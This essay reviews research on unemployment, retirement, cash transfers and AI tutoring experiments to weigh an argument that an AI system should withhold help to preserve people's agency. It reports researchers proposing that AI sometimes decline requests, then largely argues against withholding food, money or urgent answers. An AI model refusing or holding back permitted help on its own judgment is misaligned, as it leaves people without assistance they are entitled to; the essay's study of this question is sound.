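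A year later, participants were still doing better than similar unemployed people in nearby towns, by about as much as in the first comparison. This suggests the benefits may last, although only 30 percent of the people contacted in those towns answered the survey.

Nobody in the study received the extra money without the job. Kasy and Lehner think that 390 euros a month is unlikely to explain such large effects, and they cite studies in which cash did little for well-being. But the money raised participants' incomes by 44 percent. That is close to the smallest increase in the German cash trial, which found substantial gains from money alone. The Austrian results show that a decently paid, well-chosen job is better than unemployment benefits. We have to rely mostly on the refugee camps for evidence that work adds something beyond money.

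The program does offer some evidence on effort. The short-term unemployed in Gramatneusiedl found work faster than those in comparison towns, even though knowing that a job would be available after nine months might have led them to stop looking. Over three and a half years, participants also spent slightly more days in unsubsidized jobs than the long-term unemployed elsewhere, 198 compared with 169.

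*What Do Unemployed Workers Want* (Lehner, 2026), a survey experiment, found that most unemployed Austrians supported a guaranteed income and that support for guaranteed jobs was even stronger. Hardly anyone favored the income while opposing the jobs. The survey presented the income as a replacement for existing benefits and the jobs as an addition to them, which probably tilted the answers toward jobs. Respondents were much more willing to accept a guaranteed job at 1,500 euros a month than at 1,000, roughly the average unemployment benefit. This suggests that for many of them, the latent benefits of work were not enough reason to take a job that didn't raise their income.

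### Offering activity and refusing help

Both programs helped by adding something to people's lives, without cutting their food or money to push them into work. The refugees who got the job kept their food rations, and the Austrians could decline the job and keep their benefits. This counts against the third premise of the withholding argument, that an AI has no better way to protect people's agency than to hold back help. If people lack activity and recognition, taking away part of their income doesn't provide either.

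In *Welfare for the 21st century* (Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, 2026), Kasy and Lehner make a related case against work requirements. They argue that if people choose what is best for them, a work requirement can only take options away, because anyone who would benefit from a job can accept one and keep the unconditional money as well.

A supporter of withholding help would reject the assumption that people choose what is best for them. The refugees provide evidence for and against that assumption. Most of those who had tried the job recognized its value, and many gave up money to continue. But as Hussam and colleagues point out, the refugees could have organized something similar for themselves and had not. An AI that waited for people to ask for activity might wait a long time, but it could offer them activity without refusing anything they asked for.

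The refugees had reason to believe that aid organizations needed their counts. With unlimited AI help, a few cameras could do the counting, so the job would be useful only if the AI left it for people who wanted it. That would be a mild form of withholding, since everyone would still receive food and medicine. Neither study shows whether people would value a task they knew a machine could finish in a second. Werner's work at the museum comes closest, because no employer had wanted his labor, but in 2020 the museum still needed a person to do it.

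## Retirees and Gulf citizens: living without needing a market wage

Unlike the people of Marienthal, most retirees in rich countries have a secure income without a wage. Many citizens of the Gulf states had something similar for decades, because their governments gave them jobs that paid well whatever the market would have paid. Chan and colleagues compare both groups with the unemployed, lottery winners and financially dependent spouses to learn why some people do well without an ordinary job and others don't. They chose the studies for their review by their own judgment and did not pool the results statistically, so their conclusions depend partly on which studies they picked.

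### How retirees fare

In large American surveys, more than 90 percent of retirees are satisfied with their lives, even though retirement usually comes with a lower income and declining health. Their satisfaction at one point in time doesn't show how retirement affected them, so studies that follow people from work into retirement are more useful. *Profiling retirees in the retirement transition and adjustment process* (Mo Wang, 2007) followed two samples of about 1,000 Americans each. According to Chan and colleagues, well-being hardly changed for about 70 percent of these retirees, fell at first and then recovered for 25 percent, and improved steadily for about 5 percent, often after they left stressful or unhappy circumstances. Wang found no group that declined for good. But the samples included only people who lived at least eight years or so into retirement, which leaves out many of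 those in the worst health.

Newer European evidence suggests a small benefit that fades. *Retirement timing, living arrangements and mental health* (Maddock, Simmons and colleagues, 2026) followed 10,698 people in 20 countries from work into retirement. Depressed people may retire earlier, so the researchers looked at people who retired because they had reached the official pension age. Retirement lowered their score for depressive symptoms by 0.26 points on a 12-point scale, where the average was about 2. In a separate analysis of the whole sample, symptoms began to rise again about two years after retirement.

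Retirees lose a little of their sense of purpose on average, but people who leave physically demanding jobs with little freedom often gain some. Volunteering seems to help. Some studies find benefits from one hour a week, little extra benefit beyond two, and larger gains for people who feel appreciated. Healthy and sociable people are probably more likely to volunteer, so these studies may overstate the benefit. Still, Chan and colleagues infer that people may need far less organized activity than a full-time job provides.

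### Chosen and forced exits

Chan and colleagues estimate that 20 to 30 percent of retirees feel they had no choice about retiring, usually because of poor health, a lost job or a relative who needed care. *Predictors of Retirement Voluntariness Using Canadian Longitudinal Study on Aging Data* (MacLean, Wolfson and colleagues, 2024) reports a figure of 28 percent among 2,080 recent retirees in Canada. *Involuntary retirement and organizational climates*, a Dutch study, cites estimates from elsewhere of 10 to 40 percent. In the Dutch study itself, the most common reason was reaching the pension age.

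Retirees who feel they were forced out of work have worse mental and physical health than those who chose to retire, even after researchers adjust for earlier health, income and type of job. Chan and colleagues conclude from this that choice matters more to well-being than whether a person works. They find the same pattern among mothers. In one study, mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job were worse off than any other group, including those who had to work but would rather have been at home.

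Retirees themselves judge whether their exit was forced, and unhappy people may be more inclined to say that it was. Hansson, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Retirement as risk or relief?*, could partly address this problem because they surveyed the same Swedes every year for up to nine years. People who felt forced out were less satisfied with their lives and also gained less from retiring. A permanently gloomy outlook would lower someone's scores both before and after retirement, so it can't easily explain the smaller gain.

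If AI did every job, many people would have to stop working whether they wanted to or not. A bookkeeper who had wanted to stop might flourish, while a colleague who loved the work might suffer on the same income. But making people keep working would also take away a choice. *Wellbeing and Retirement in Europe*, a 2025 review, describes research on older people who felt forced to keep their jobs. Their well-being was lower while they worked, and some of the difference remained after they retired. An AI that held back help so that people still had to work would put many of them in the same position.

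### Memory after retirement

Memory studies could give the withholding argument stronger support if they showed that people lose abilities they no longer need at work. Chan and colleagues treat this loss as established. Their main source, *Mental Retirement* (Rohwedder and Willis, 2009), used surveys of people aged 60 to 64 in the United States, England and 11 other European countries. Interviewers read out ten nouns and asked people to repeat as many as they could, once immediately and again about five minutes later. The average score was just under 10 out of 20.

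People with failing memories may retire early, so a simple comparison of retirees and workers would exaggerate the harm. Rohwedder and Willis got around this by using differences in pension rules, because governments don't set pension ages according to how well their citizens remember words. They reasoned as follows:

1. If the share of people in their early sixties who qualified for an early pension was 10 percentage points higher in one country than in another, the share without paid work was about 5.2 points higher.
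2. The country's average memory score was also about 0.36 words lower.
3. If pension rules affect memory only by changing who works, those 5.2 percent of people must account for the whole drop. Each would have lost 0.36 / 0.052, or about 6.9 words.

A fuller analysis of individuals put the loss at 4.7 words, still almost half the average score. Rohwedder and Willis argue that such a large effect is plausible because it builds up over years and may start before retirement. A 50-year-old who expects to stop at 57 has less reason to learn new skills than one who expects to work until 65.

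The third step is the weakest. Bingley and Martinello (2013), in *Mental retirement and schooling*, found that people who qualified for pensions earlier also tended to have spent fewer years in school, which lowers memory scores in old age. They attribute much of retirement's apparent harm to memory to this difference in schooling. Fonseca, Kapteyn and Zamarro (2016) repeated several studies of retirement and memory on the original data and found that changing the statistical model often altered the results substantially.

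Sato, Noguchi and Inoue found the opposite in a more recent study that also used pension ages, *Heterogeneity in the association between retirement and cognitive function* (2025). They started with employed people in 19 countries, recorded who had retired two years later, and tested everyone's memory two years after that. Retirees remembered 1.35 more words than people who were still working, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 2.4. The benefit was larger for people who had been healthier and better off.

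The timing of retirement may explain some of the disagreement. In the Swedish data, Hansson and colleagues found that people who retired at 61 tended to benefit, whereas reasoning and memory declined in those who retired at 69. Mental decline is not yet an established effect of not working, and the size of the 2009 estimate is a reason to trust it less.

### The expectation that adults should have a job

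Some of the harm of unemployment may come from what other people expect. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, tested this with German survey data from 1984 to 2009. They relied on a theory by the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, in which well-being depends partly on goods and free time and partly on identity, meaning how well people live up to what is expected of their group. If I stands for the identity part, the theory predicts:

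I(working age, no job) < I(working age, job) = I(retirement age, no job)

Someone who retires from a job meets social expectations before and after, so the part of their satisfaction that comes from identity shouldn't change. A long-term unemployed person who retires still has no job, but nobody expects a pensioner to have one, so satisfaction should rise.

The data fit this prediction. Among 696 long-term unemployed people, average life satisfaction rose from 6.12 to 6.47 on a scale from 0 to 10 in the year they retired. Getting married raises life satisfaction by about 0.2 points, according to VoxEU's *How retiring makes unemployed happier*, a summary of the study. Among about 2,100 people who retired from jobs, average life satisfaction stayed at 7.2. The unemployed already had their days free, and their household incomes rose by only 6 percent. The gain was clearest for men. Women who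 had spent little time unemployed earlier in their lives hardly gained.

In a wider European study, Chan and colleagues similarly found that depression among the unemployed fell by 23 percent once they passed their country's early retirement age, with no significant increase in state payments or social activity.

Expectations are not the only possible explanation. A pension is secure for life, while unemployment benefits can come with means tests and a duty to look for work. David Fryer, who blamed poverty and insecurity for the harm of unemployment, would expect people to feel better once they knew what they would live on. Relief from job hunting probably also helped. According to VoxEU, a typical unemployed man gained about 0.3 points, but one who had been looking for work gained nearly 0.7.

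The German results also complicate the claim that choice matters most. Many unemployed people on means-tested benefits had to retire as soon as they qualified for a pension. In a poster on the same research, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb report an even larger gain among people whose retirement was an outside event rather than their own decision. People seem able to do well after leaving the workforce involuntarily if it gives them a status they accept. The study included only retirees who did not intend to go back to work, so it can't show how people fare when they reject the change.

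British evidence suggests that the expectation to work is weaker where fewer people meet it. *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (Clark, 2003) used seven years of a household survey that included 12 questions about mental distress. Unemployed people felt better when more people in their region were unemployed, or when their partner or others in their household were. The effect was much stronger for men. The survey followed the same people over time, so Clark could rule out lasting differences in temperament as the explanation. The working paper behind the article (Clark, 2001) also found that other people's unemployment often made those with jobs feel worse.

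If expectations cause part of the harm, studies of today's unemployed overstate how bad joblessness would be if hardly anyone had a job. But shared unemployment doesn't always protect people. People in Marienthal became apathetic even though most families there were out of work, but poverty was at least partly to blame. Chan and colleagues also mention a Danish study in which losing a job raised the risk of death more where local unemployment was high.

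When people are less expected to work, they might feel less shame about being unemployed but also make less effort to find a job. *Can Subjective Well-Being Predict Unemployment Length?*, which covers 16 years of the British survey, confirms that unemployed people are happier among others without jobs and finds that they also search less for work. Although supporters of withholding help could see this as proof that comfort weakens the will, looking for a job is useful only if there are jobs to find, so giving up the search might be reasonable under abundance.

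Chan and colleagues expect the old norms to last for some time, especially if AI takes only some people's jobs. In a recent American poll, 67 percent of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. The review's most important limitation, by its own account, is that its evidence comes from modern, largely post-industrial societies, which may differ greatly from future ones. Retirees and the unemployed grew up in places where adults were expected to earn a living, and no study can show how they would have felt without that upbringing.

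### A career already behind them

Retirees may be content partly because they have completed a career. Many people regard a pension as a reward for decades of work, but few would regard a 25-year-old's identical income and free time that way. If contentment depends on having earned one's leisure, the good results for retirees are weak evidence about people who never had a career.

The German study partly tests whether people have to earn a satisfying retirement by working right up to it. People who spent their last years before retirement unemployed returned, once retired, to the level of satisfaction they had before losing their jobs. VoxEU's summary concludes that nobody seems to need an unbroken career to enjoy retirement.

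But these people did have careers. The pension that let unemployed Germans retire at 60 required at least 15 years in the public system, and from 1992 it also required contributions in eight of the ten years before retirement. The result shows that a few years of unemployment at the end of a career don't spoil retirement, but not that someone who never worked would feel just as well.

The people who gain a sense of purpose after leaving hard, low-status jobs give better reason for optimism. Their contentment can't come from having enjoyed the work, though it could still come from feeling that they had done their share. Retirees also have friends, habits and skills that took decades to acquire, often at work. Some research finds that unemployment in youth does especially lasting psychological harm, but young people without jobs today are fully expected to work, and many are also poor.

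Chan and colleagues suggest studying people who save enough to retire early, often in their thirties or forties. That would help separate the effect of old age from the effect of not working. It would not settle how not needing a wage affects careers, because early retirees have usually worked hard to be able to stop.

### Gulf citizens and two kinds of dependency

The experience of Gulf citizens is useful because their income depended on the state rather than on the market value of what they did. It can't show how people live without work, since most of them had jobs. In 2001, most Gulf states employed more than 60 percent of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90 percent. These jobs were secure, relatively undemanding and better paid than private ones. Chan and colleagues report that public employees in Arab countries say they are happier and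 more satisfied with life than private employees do, but acknowledge that the perks may explain this.

The arrangement came under strain when oil prices collapsed in 2014. Governments tried to move citizens into private companies, but many wanted more pay than those companies offered, and many needed more training. Some young people had long preferred to wait unemployed for a government post. Governments also cut subsidies on necessities. When people objected, the authorities often restricted political activity and increased repression.

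Two kinds of dependency are relevant here, and they call for different remedies. People are psychologically dependent if they have lost the ability or will to do without help, and politically dependent if someone else controls what they live on and they have no power to object or go elsewhere.

Waiting for a government job can be a sensible choice when public jobs pay more for less work, so the young people who waited were not necessarily psychologically dependent. The need for training is better evidence of lost ability, though schools and employers may be as much to blame as generous support. The conflict over subsidies is a clearer case of political dependency. Citizens who protested had not become passive, but they had little control over the outcome. The Gulf governments were already authoritarian before oil prices fell, so dependence on the state can't fully explain the repression.

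Research on marriage shows the same difference on a smaller scale. Women with their own income are more likely to leave an unhappy marriage, but no more likely to leave a happy one. When couples divorce after the age of 50, women's standard of living falls by 45 percent on average and men's by 21 percent. A wife who can't afford to leave may be as capable and determined as ever, but she lacks bargaining power.

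The argument for withholding help is about psychological dependency. Withholding help would do little about political dependency and could make it worse, because an AI that decides how much people receive has the same kind of power over them as a government that can cut their subsidies. Legal rights to the help, part-ownership of the machines, or a choice of suppliers would address political dependency more directly.

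### Whether cash would be enough

In their review, Chan and colleagues conclude that cash payments such as basic income are valuable but fall well short of what people would need if AI took over most work. Cash replaces the wage but not the latent benefits of a job, and it doesn't remove the stigma of unemployment. It can also leave people dependent on whoever pays. They therefore recommend supplementing cash with options such as volunteering, civic roles and state-funded jobs.

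The review reaches this conclusion without covering any basic income trials. Chan and colleagues left them out because people in those trials generally work or need to work, and because the trials already get plenty of attention in debates about AI. The first reason is a good one, since someone with a temporary $1,000 a month is in a very different position from a pensioner. But the trials are also the most direct evidence of what cash does for people, and the German trial found lasting gains in well-being, a more favorable result than the review's conclusion would lead readers to expect.

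Nearly all of the German recipients had jobs, however, so they received the money in addition to whatever else they got from their work. In the Rohingya camps, where hardly anyone had a job, cash did much less for well-being than work did. That supports Chan and colleagues' view, although cash might do more for people who were free to use it and whose neighbors didn't expect them to have a job.

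## Experiments on AI that does the task for people

Unlike a cash transfer, an AI can do a task for people. Experiments on this kind of help are recent. In most of them, researchers let some people work or study with an AI, then take it away and compare them with people who never had it.

### Fifteen minutes with GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. The experiments tested whether people who had used an AI could still solve problems alone, and whether they still persisted, meaning that they kept trying at a hard task when free to give up.

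The first experiment consisted of 15 fraction problems, such as (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. For the first 12, the AI group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a panel beside the problem. The AI already had the solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. The panel then disappeared, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants knew from the instructions that the AI would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones. They could skip any problem. They earned a flat $2.60 with no penalty for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treat a skip as a decision not to try.

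The second experiment repeated the first with some corrections, and the third used reading passages instead of fractions. The table shows how people did on the last three problems, when nobody had the AI. An asterisk marks a difference that isn't statistically significant.

| | People analyzed | Solved: AI group | Solved: comparison group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
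| 1. Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, corrected design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10%* | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a flaw that could explain all of the gap in solved problems. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, because they wanted to study people who could do basic fractions. But people in the AI group could meet this requirement by copying the AI's answers. This rule and an attention check removed 25 percent of the comparison group but only 3 percent of the AI group, so more people who were bad at fractions stayed in the AI group. If all the dropped participants had failed all three final problems, both groups would have solved about 55 percent of those problems.

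Liu and colleagues recognized the problem. In the second experiment, they gave everyone three easy problems before the AI appeared and used those to decide whom to drop. This removed similar shares of both groups. They also gave the comparison group a panel of worked examples, which disappeared at the same point as the AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 16 points to 6, though it was still larger than chance would easily produce. The gap in skipping shrank to 3 points, or about one extra skipped problem for every 11 people, which could well be chance.

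In the reading experiment, participants saw two short texts that disagreed, for instance about whether esports are sports, and chose how one author would reply to the other. They answered five such questions with or without GPT-5, then three alone. Liu and colleagues also counted an answer as a skip if it came within five seconds, since nobody could have read the texts that fast. The AI group clearly skipped more this time, but the numbers are small, with roughly 20 skipped questions compared with two or three in the comparison group. When the researchers left out the AI group's two lowest scorers, its skip rate fell from 8 to 6 percent, and the difference between the groups remained significant.

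There is fairly good evidence that people solved fewer problems after losing the AI. The evidence that they gave up sooner is weaker, because it rests mainly on the smallest of the three experiments.

The drop in solved problems may also overstate the harm from using AI. The comparison group had just worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems, while many people in the AI group had copied the answers, so some of the gap may be the benefit of practice. A third group that spent those ten minutes watching a film would have helped separate harm from missed practice. If that group had done as badly as the AI users, it would have shown that using the AI didn't teach people anything, but didn't harm them either.

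Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why persistence might fall. When an AI finishes a task in seconds, people may come to expect that speed, and then working alone feels harder than it did before. People who never struggle with a problem also don't find out what they are capable of, so they may give up on problems they could have solved. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments tested neither. A simpler possibility is that people were annoyed when the AI was taken away. Losing GPT-5 halfway through is a bigger loss than losing a panel of worked examples, and someone paid a flat fee has little reason to keep trying while annoyed.

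### Answers and hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the AI. Sixty-one percent said they had mainly asked for answers, 27 percent said they had asked for hints or clarifications, and 12 percent said they had not used it. The people who asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems and skipped 13 percent. Those who asked for hints solved 76 percent and skipped 5 percent, about the same as the comparison group.

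The loss therefore seems to fall on people who let the AI do the work. But participants chose how to use the AI, and people who ask for answers may give up more easily anyway. All the groups did about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, but this is only partly reassuring. The people who ignored the AI solved 89 percent of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than the comparison group, which had no AI. Ignoring the AI can't have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start, a difference the easy problems didn't measure.

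We can roughly correct for this. People were randomly assigned to get the AI or not, so the two groups should have been alike, and the AI group's solve rate was 6 points lower. If asking for hints and ignoring the AI had no effect, the whole loss came from the 61 percent who asked for answers, who lost about 10 points on average. That is close to the 12 points by which they trailed the comparison group, so differences between the people who asked for answers and the rest may explain only a little of their poor result.

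A trial in Turkey avoided the problem because students didn't choose which kind of help they got. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which involved nearly a thousand high school math students. Some practiced with a tutor that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others had a guarded version that used teachers' input and gave hints rather than answers. A comparison group had only the textbook and their notes, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education*.

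During practice, the plain chatbot raised students' grades by 48 percent and the guarded tutor raised them by 127 percent. On a later exam without AI, students who had practiced with the plain chatbot scored 17 percent lower than the comparison group, and those who had used the guarded tutor scored about the same as the comparison group.

This trial gives better evidence than the survey answers do that the form of help matters. The guarded tutor prevented the loss while still helping students, who did better in practice with it than with the plain chatbot. But they learned no more than they would have from a textbook, even though their practice grades more than doubled. The guarded tutor also had the teachers' input, which the plain chatbot lacked, so the trial can't show how much of its advantage came from holding back answers.

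### Students who learned more with ordinary chatbots

Other studies have found that people learn more with an AI that answers whatever they ask. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. They randomly chose which students could use AI. Those students had an ordinary ChatGPT account open on their screens, and 68 percent of them used some form of AI. All the students then took a short test without any help.

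Students who were allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher than those who weren't. When everyone took another unaided test a week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead. Their essays were hardly better while they had the AI, but when they wrote without it a week later, they wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question. They had enjoyed the task more and spent about as long on it as the others, with less of that time spent writing and more spent reading and searching.

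Whether students got answers or hints mattered here too. Contractor and Reyes used the chat logs to classify about half of the AI users as working with the AI, mostly by asking it to explain things, and about a third as having it do the work. The first group kept their gains in test scores, but the second group's essays improved only while they had the AI. As in the fraction experiment, students chose for themselves how to use the AI.

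AI may have helped these students but set back the people doing fractions partly because the tasks differed. An explanation of gene editing gives a beginner something to remember, whereas fractions take practice, and copying an answer provides none. The students also had a reason to learn, because they knew a test was coming and their performance affected what they earned. The people doing fractions got the same fee whatever they did. Neither study varied the pay, so we can't tell how much this incentive mattered, but it would matter a great deal if learning no longer led to a better income.

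An experiment in Germany tested whether it is better to make students wait for AI help. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, had 334 university students prepare for an exam that they were paid to do well on. Some had only the textbook, some could use an AI tutor throughout, and some could use it only after a period of reading on their own. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access did significantly better than those who had to wait.

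AI designed by teachers has also improved learning. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams, though the true figure could be from 0.06 to 0.59.

### Three tutors in ordinary classes

Three further trials that reported in 2026 followed students for weeks or months, and their results point different ways.

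The most favorable result comes from Sierra Leone. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms. Half the classrooms used the company's AI tutor in about half of their math lessons for eight weeks. Test scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. Students who were already good at math gained the most. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote and scored the tests.

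Students in these classrooms rarely used the AI to avoid work. Only 5 percent of the conversations were mainly attempts to get an answer, and only 2 percent of the tutor's messages gave one. Teachers planned each lesson, students worked in pairs, and the class discussed the results. The trial therefore shows what AI can add to a well-organized lesson, but not what students would do with an AI that did the work for them.

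*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports on a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where students who were behind in math practiced on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what the website achieves without AI. This tutor also withheld answers, but students mostly did not use it. Nearly every student tried it at least once, yet the typical student sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and used it in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they had made a mistake. Most messages were one or two words long or a click on a suggested prompt.

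Building an AI that guides people instead of answering can protect them only if they use it. Most of the students in Tennessee ignored such a tutor, and they had nothing to lose by doing so. Outside a classroom, someone who finds the guidance tiresome can switch to a chatbot that just answers.

The third trial found harm, but the cause is unclear. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors at a large American university would add an AI assistant to their courses. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the assistant. Students in those sections also took part much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower with the assistant, but this result is less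 certain.

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 percent of the students who had access ever opened the assistant, and 40 percent of those did so only once. If these students alone accounted for the 0.29 drop, they would have had to fall by an average of about 1.9 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3 percent, and one or two conversations with a chatbot could hardly do that. Instructors also differ in how they grade and how much they use the course website, and because there were so few instructors, chance may have put the stricter ones in the group with the assistant.

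Even if the harm was real, it would not show what tutoring does, because the assistant answered questions directly by default. By Bartanen's account, only two instructors finished the term with its tutoring mode switched on. Jing Liu told Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, that AI in education is neither "all good" nor "all bad", and released a more hopeful study at the same time. In that study, middle schoolers in Arizona who regularly used an AI tutor did better in math, though they may have been keener students to begin with. Half of the 6,000 students used it at least a little every week. Liu suspects they liked talking aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher.

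### Nearly three years of homework

All of these trials are short compared with a school career, and the longer-term evidence comes from studies without random assignment. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes a study of ALEKS, an online math platform that more than four million students use each year. Sina Rismanchian, a doctoral student, and researchers at the publisher McGraw Hill compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graphing problems, which are much harder to give to one.

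Before ChatGPT came out, there was no such difference between word problems and graphing problems. Afterward, students spent less and less time on word problems but about as long as before on graphing problems. By late 2025, time per word problem had fallen by 31 percent among high school students and 27 percent among college students. On supervised college placement tests, the share of word problems students answered correctly fell from about 80 percent to about 60 percent. Their results on graphing problems did not decline, so the pandemic or a general slump in math is unlikely to be the reason. The researchers couldn't see whether anyone was using AI, but it is hard to think of another cause that would affect only the problems a chatbot can easily do.

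The supervised tests are also rare evidence about persistence after years of available AI. Students watched by a proctor got more word problems wrong than students had before ChatGPT, but they spent as long on them, so they don't seem to have stopped trying. This is only a hint, because a placement test matters to the people taking it and time spent isn't the same as effort. Still, it suggests that people can lose a skill and remain willing to work at it when they have a reason to.

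### If nobody takes the AI away

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests that remove the AI. Such tests make sense in a school, where exercises are meant to teach something, but they are less useful for predicting life with unlimited AI help, because the AI would presumably stay. Most people today aren't harmed by being unable to shoe a horse, because they don't need to.

Losing skills would still matter in some ways. People who can't do a task themselves may not notice when an AI has done it badly. They would be helpless if it failed, and they would find it hard to refuse its help if they disliked the terms, which is a form of dependency. Liu and colleagues add that some simple skills are steps toward others, so a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra. These are reasons to keep some skills, but not to do every task by hand.

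Lost persistence could be more serious, because an AI can't do some things for people, such as learning to swim or ending a quarrel with a sister. If getting answers to fraction problems from an AI made people quicker to give up on these things, constant access to AI would not make up for it.

No study here has tested whether people who rely on AI for one kind of task also give up sooner on other kinds. Liu and colleagues measured persistence on the same kind of problem the AI had just been solving, minutes after it was taken away. Someone who skips a fraction because a machine does fractions better may persist as much as ever at learning the cello. A better test would give people an AI for several months, leave it switched on, and track what they chose to take up and whether they stuck with it. A simpler test would repeat the fifteen-minute experiment but end with a different kind of task,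 such as a puzzle or a drawing.

Agency also includes setting one's own aims, but in these experiments a researcher or a teacher chose the tasks. Few adults would choose to multiply fractions for $2.60, and giving up on an assigned exercise like that is weak evidence of whether a person will pursue a goal of their own.

Rismanchian's own experience is one small example of someone setting limits on his use of AI. English is not his first language, and he used ChatGPT to polish his papers until he noticed after several months that he could no longer write. He stopped using it for writing but still uses it for code. Although he had lost a skill, he could still notice the loss, decide that he minded, and act on it. One case is weak evidence, especially since people who don't notice such a loss can't report it. But it points to an outcome the trials didn't measure, which is whether people can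 set sensible limits on AI for themselves.

### Holding back an answer and leaving someone in need

Liu and colleagues argue from their results that AI systems should sometimes decline to help, as a good mentor does. When a student keeps coming back with coding problems, a good mentor eventually sees that the student is learning only to rely on help, and changes how they help or sometimes declines. Current AI systems refuse only for safety reasons. Liu and colleagues doubt that a hint mode or a limit on use will do much, because instant answers will always be tempting. They want developers to train AI systems to support people's long-term abilities as well as satisfy them now.

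There is some support for this in teaching. Students in Turkey did better with the guarded tutor than with the plain one. But the German students learned more when they had the AI from the start, and the Middlebury College undergraduates in the essay study learned more with a chatbot that refused no requests. An AI that always made people try alone first would have served both groups worse. It would need to hold back answers only when that helps, and researchers can't yet say with any confidence when it does.

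The mentor's refusal also depends on the student wanting to learn to code. A nurse working out a dose might ask an AI to multiply two fractions. It could be the same problem used in the experiment, but a patient is waiting and the nurse needs the answer. A hint would be unhelpful and might be dangerous. The same nurse might want hints that evening while studying for an exam. An AI can usually find out whether the nurse wants the answer or a hint by asking.

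When the tutor in Turkey withheld an answer, it gave students hints instead, and those students earned better practice grades than anyone else. A student who still couldn't solve a problem would have lost only a few minutes. Withholding medicine or food is different, because a patient denied antibiotics doesn't learn to make them, and a child who goes hungry for a year can't make up that year later. The argument for withholding help has to justify refusing this kind of help, and the tutoring result doesn't do that.

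None of these studies dealt with illness, hunger or danger. At most, participants went without an explanation of a math problem, and an ethics board would probably reject an experiment that withheld much more.

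## How money and AI help change the reward for effort

People in the cash trials could still earn money by working, while people in the fraction experiments could get the answer whether or not they tried. A small model of one person's choice shows how much this difference could matter.

### A model of one person's effort

A person chooses how much effort, h, to put into an activity. She picks the h that makes this sum as large as possible:

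ln(wh + T) + mh − h²/2

Here w is what a unit of effort earns and T is the support she receives, so wh + T is everything she has to live on. The logarithm, ln, means that an extra dollar is worth less to her the more she already has. The number m is how much she values the activity itself, apart from what it earns. The last term is the strain of effort, which grows faster the harder she works.

She adds effort until a little more of it would cost her as much as it brings:

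w/(wh + T) + m = h

Suppose w = 10 and m = 0.5. With no support, she chooses h = 1.28. If she receives cash of T = 10, her effort still pays as well as before, but she needs the money less, and h falls to 1.00. If AI supplies the result whatever she does, her effort earns nothing (w = 0), and h falls to 0.50. Compared with no support, cash cuts her effort by about a fifth and replacement by AI cuts it by about three fifths.

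The model's cash result is roughly realistic. OpenResearch's payments added about 40 percent to household income. In the model, support worth 40 percent of her earnings leads her to earn 32 cents less per dollar received, close to the 28 cents that Vivalt and colleagues found for households. Participants' own hours fell by 5 to 6 percent, compared with 13 percent in the model, partly because other adults in the household also worked less.

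When w = 0, the formula reduces to h = m, and T no longer affects effort. An AI that gave this person less food or money would make her poorer without making her try harder. To raise her effort, it would have to make some result depend on what she did.

### Why cash trials can't measure m

Her remaining effort under replacement depends only on m. The table shows the same calculation for people who value the activity more or less than she does.

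| Value of the activity (m) | Effort with no support | Effort with cash | Effort when AI supplies the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.62 (−38%) | 0 (−100%) |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.00 (−22%) | 0.50 (−61%) |
| 1 | 1.62 | 1.41 (−13%) | 1.00 (−38%) |
| 2 | 2.41 | 2.30 (−5%) | 2.00 (−17%) |

We can't work out m from a cash trial alone. People who enjoy the activity more respond less to cash, but someone may also keep working because she still wants the money. For the person in the model, doubling her income halves the value of an extra dollar. A second person might get nothing from the activity, but doubling her income might lower that value by only about a third. She could make the same choices in a cash trial, 1.28 without support and 1.00 with it. If AI then supplied the result, the first person would continue at 0.50 and the second would stop.

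With T = 100, about eight times what the first person used to earn, her effort falls to 0.59, which is close to m. The lottery winners who kept their jobs after winning millions are therefore better evidence about m than any cash trial. But AI could also take away part of what they valued in those jobs. The model leaves this out because it treats w and m as separate. In practice, a gardener may care less about her tomatoes once nobody needs them.

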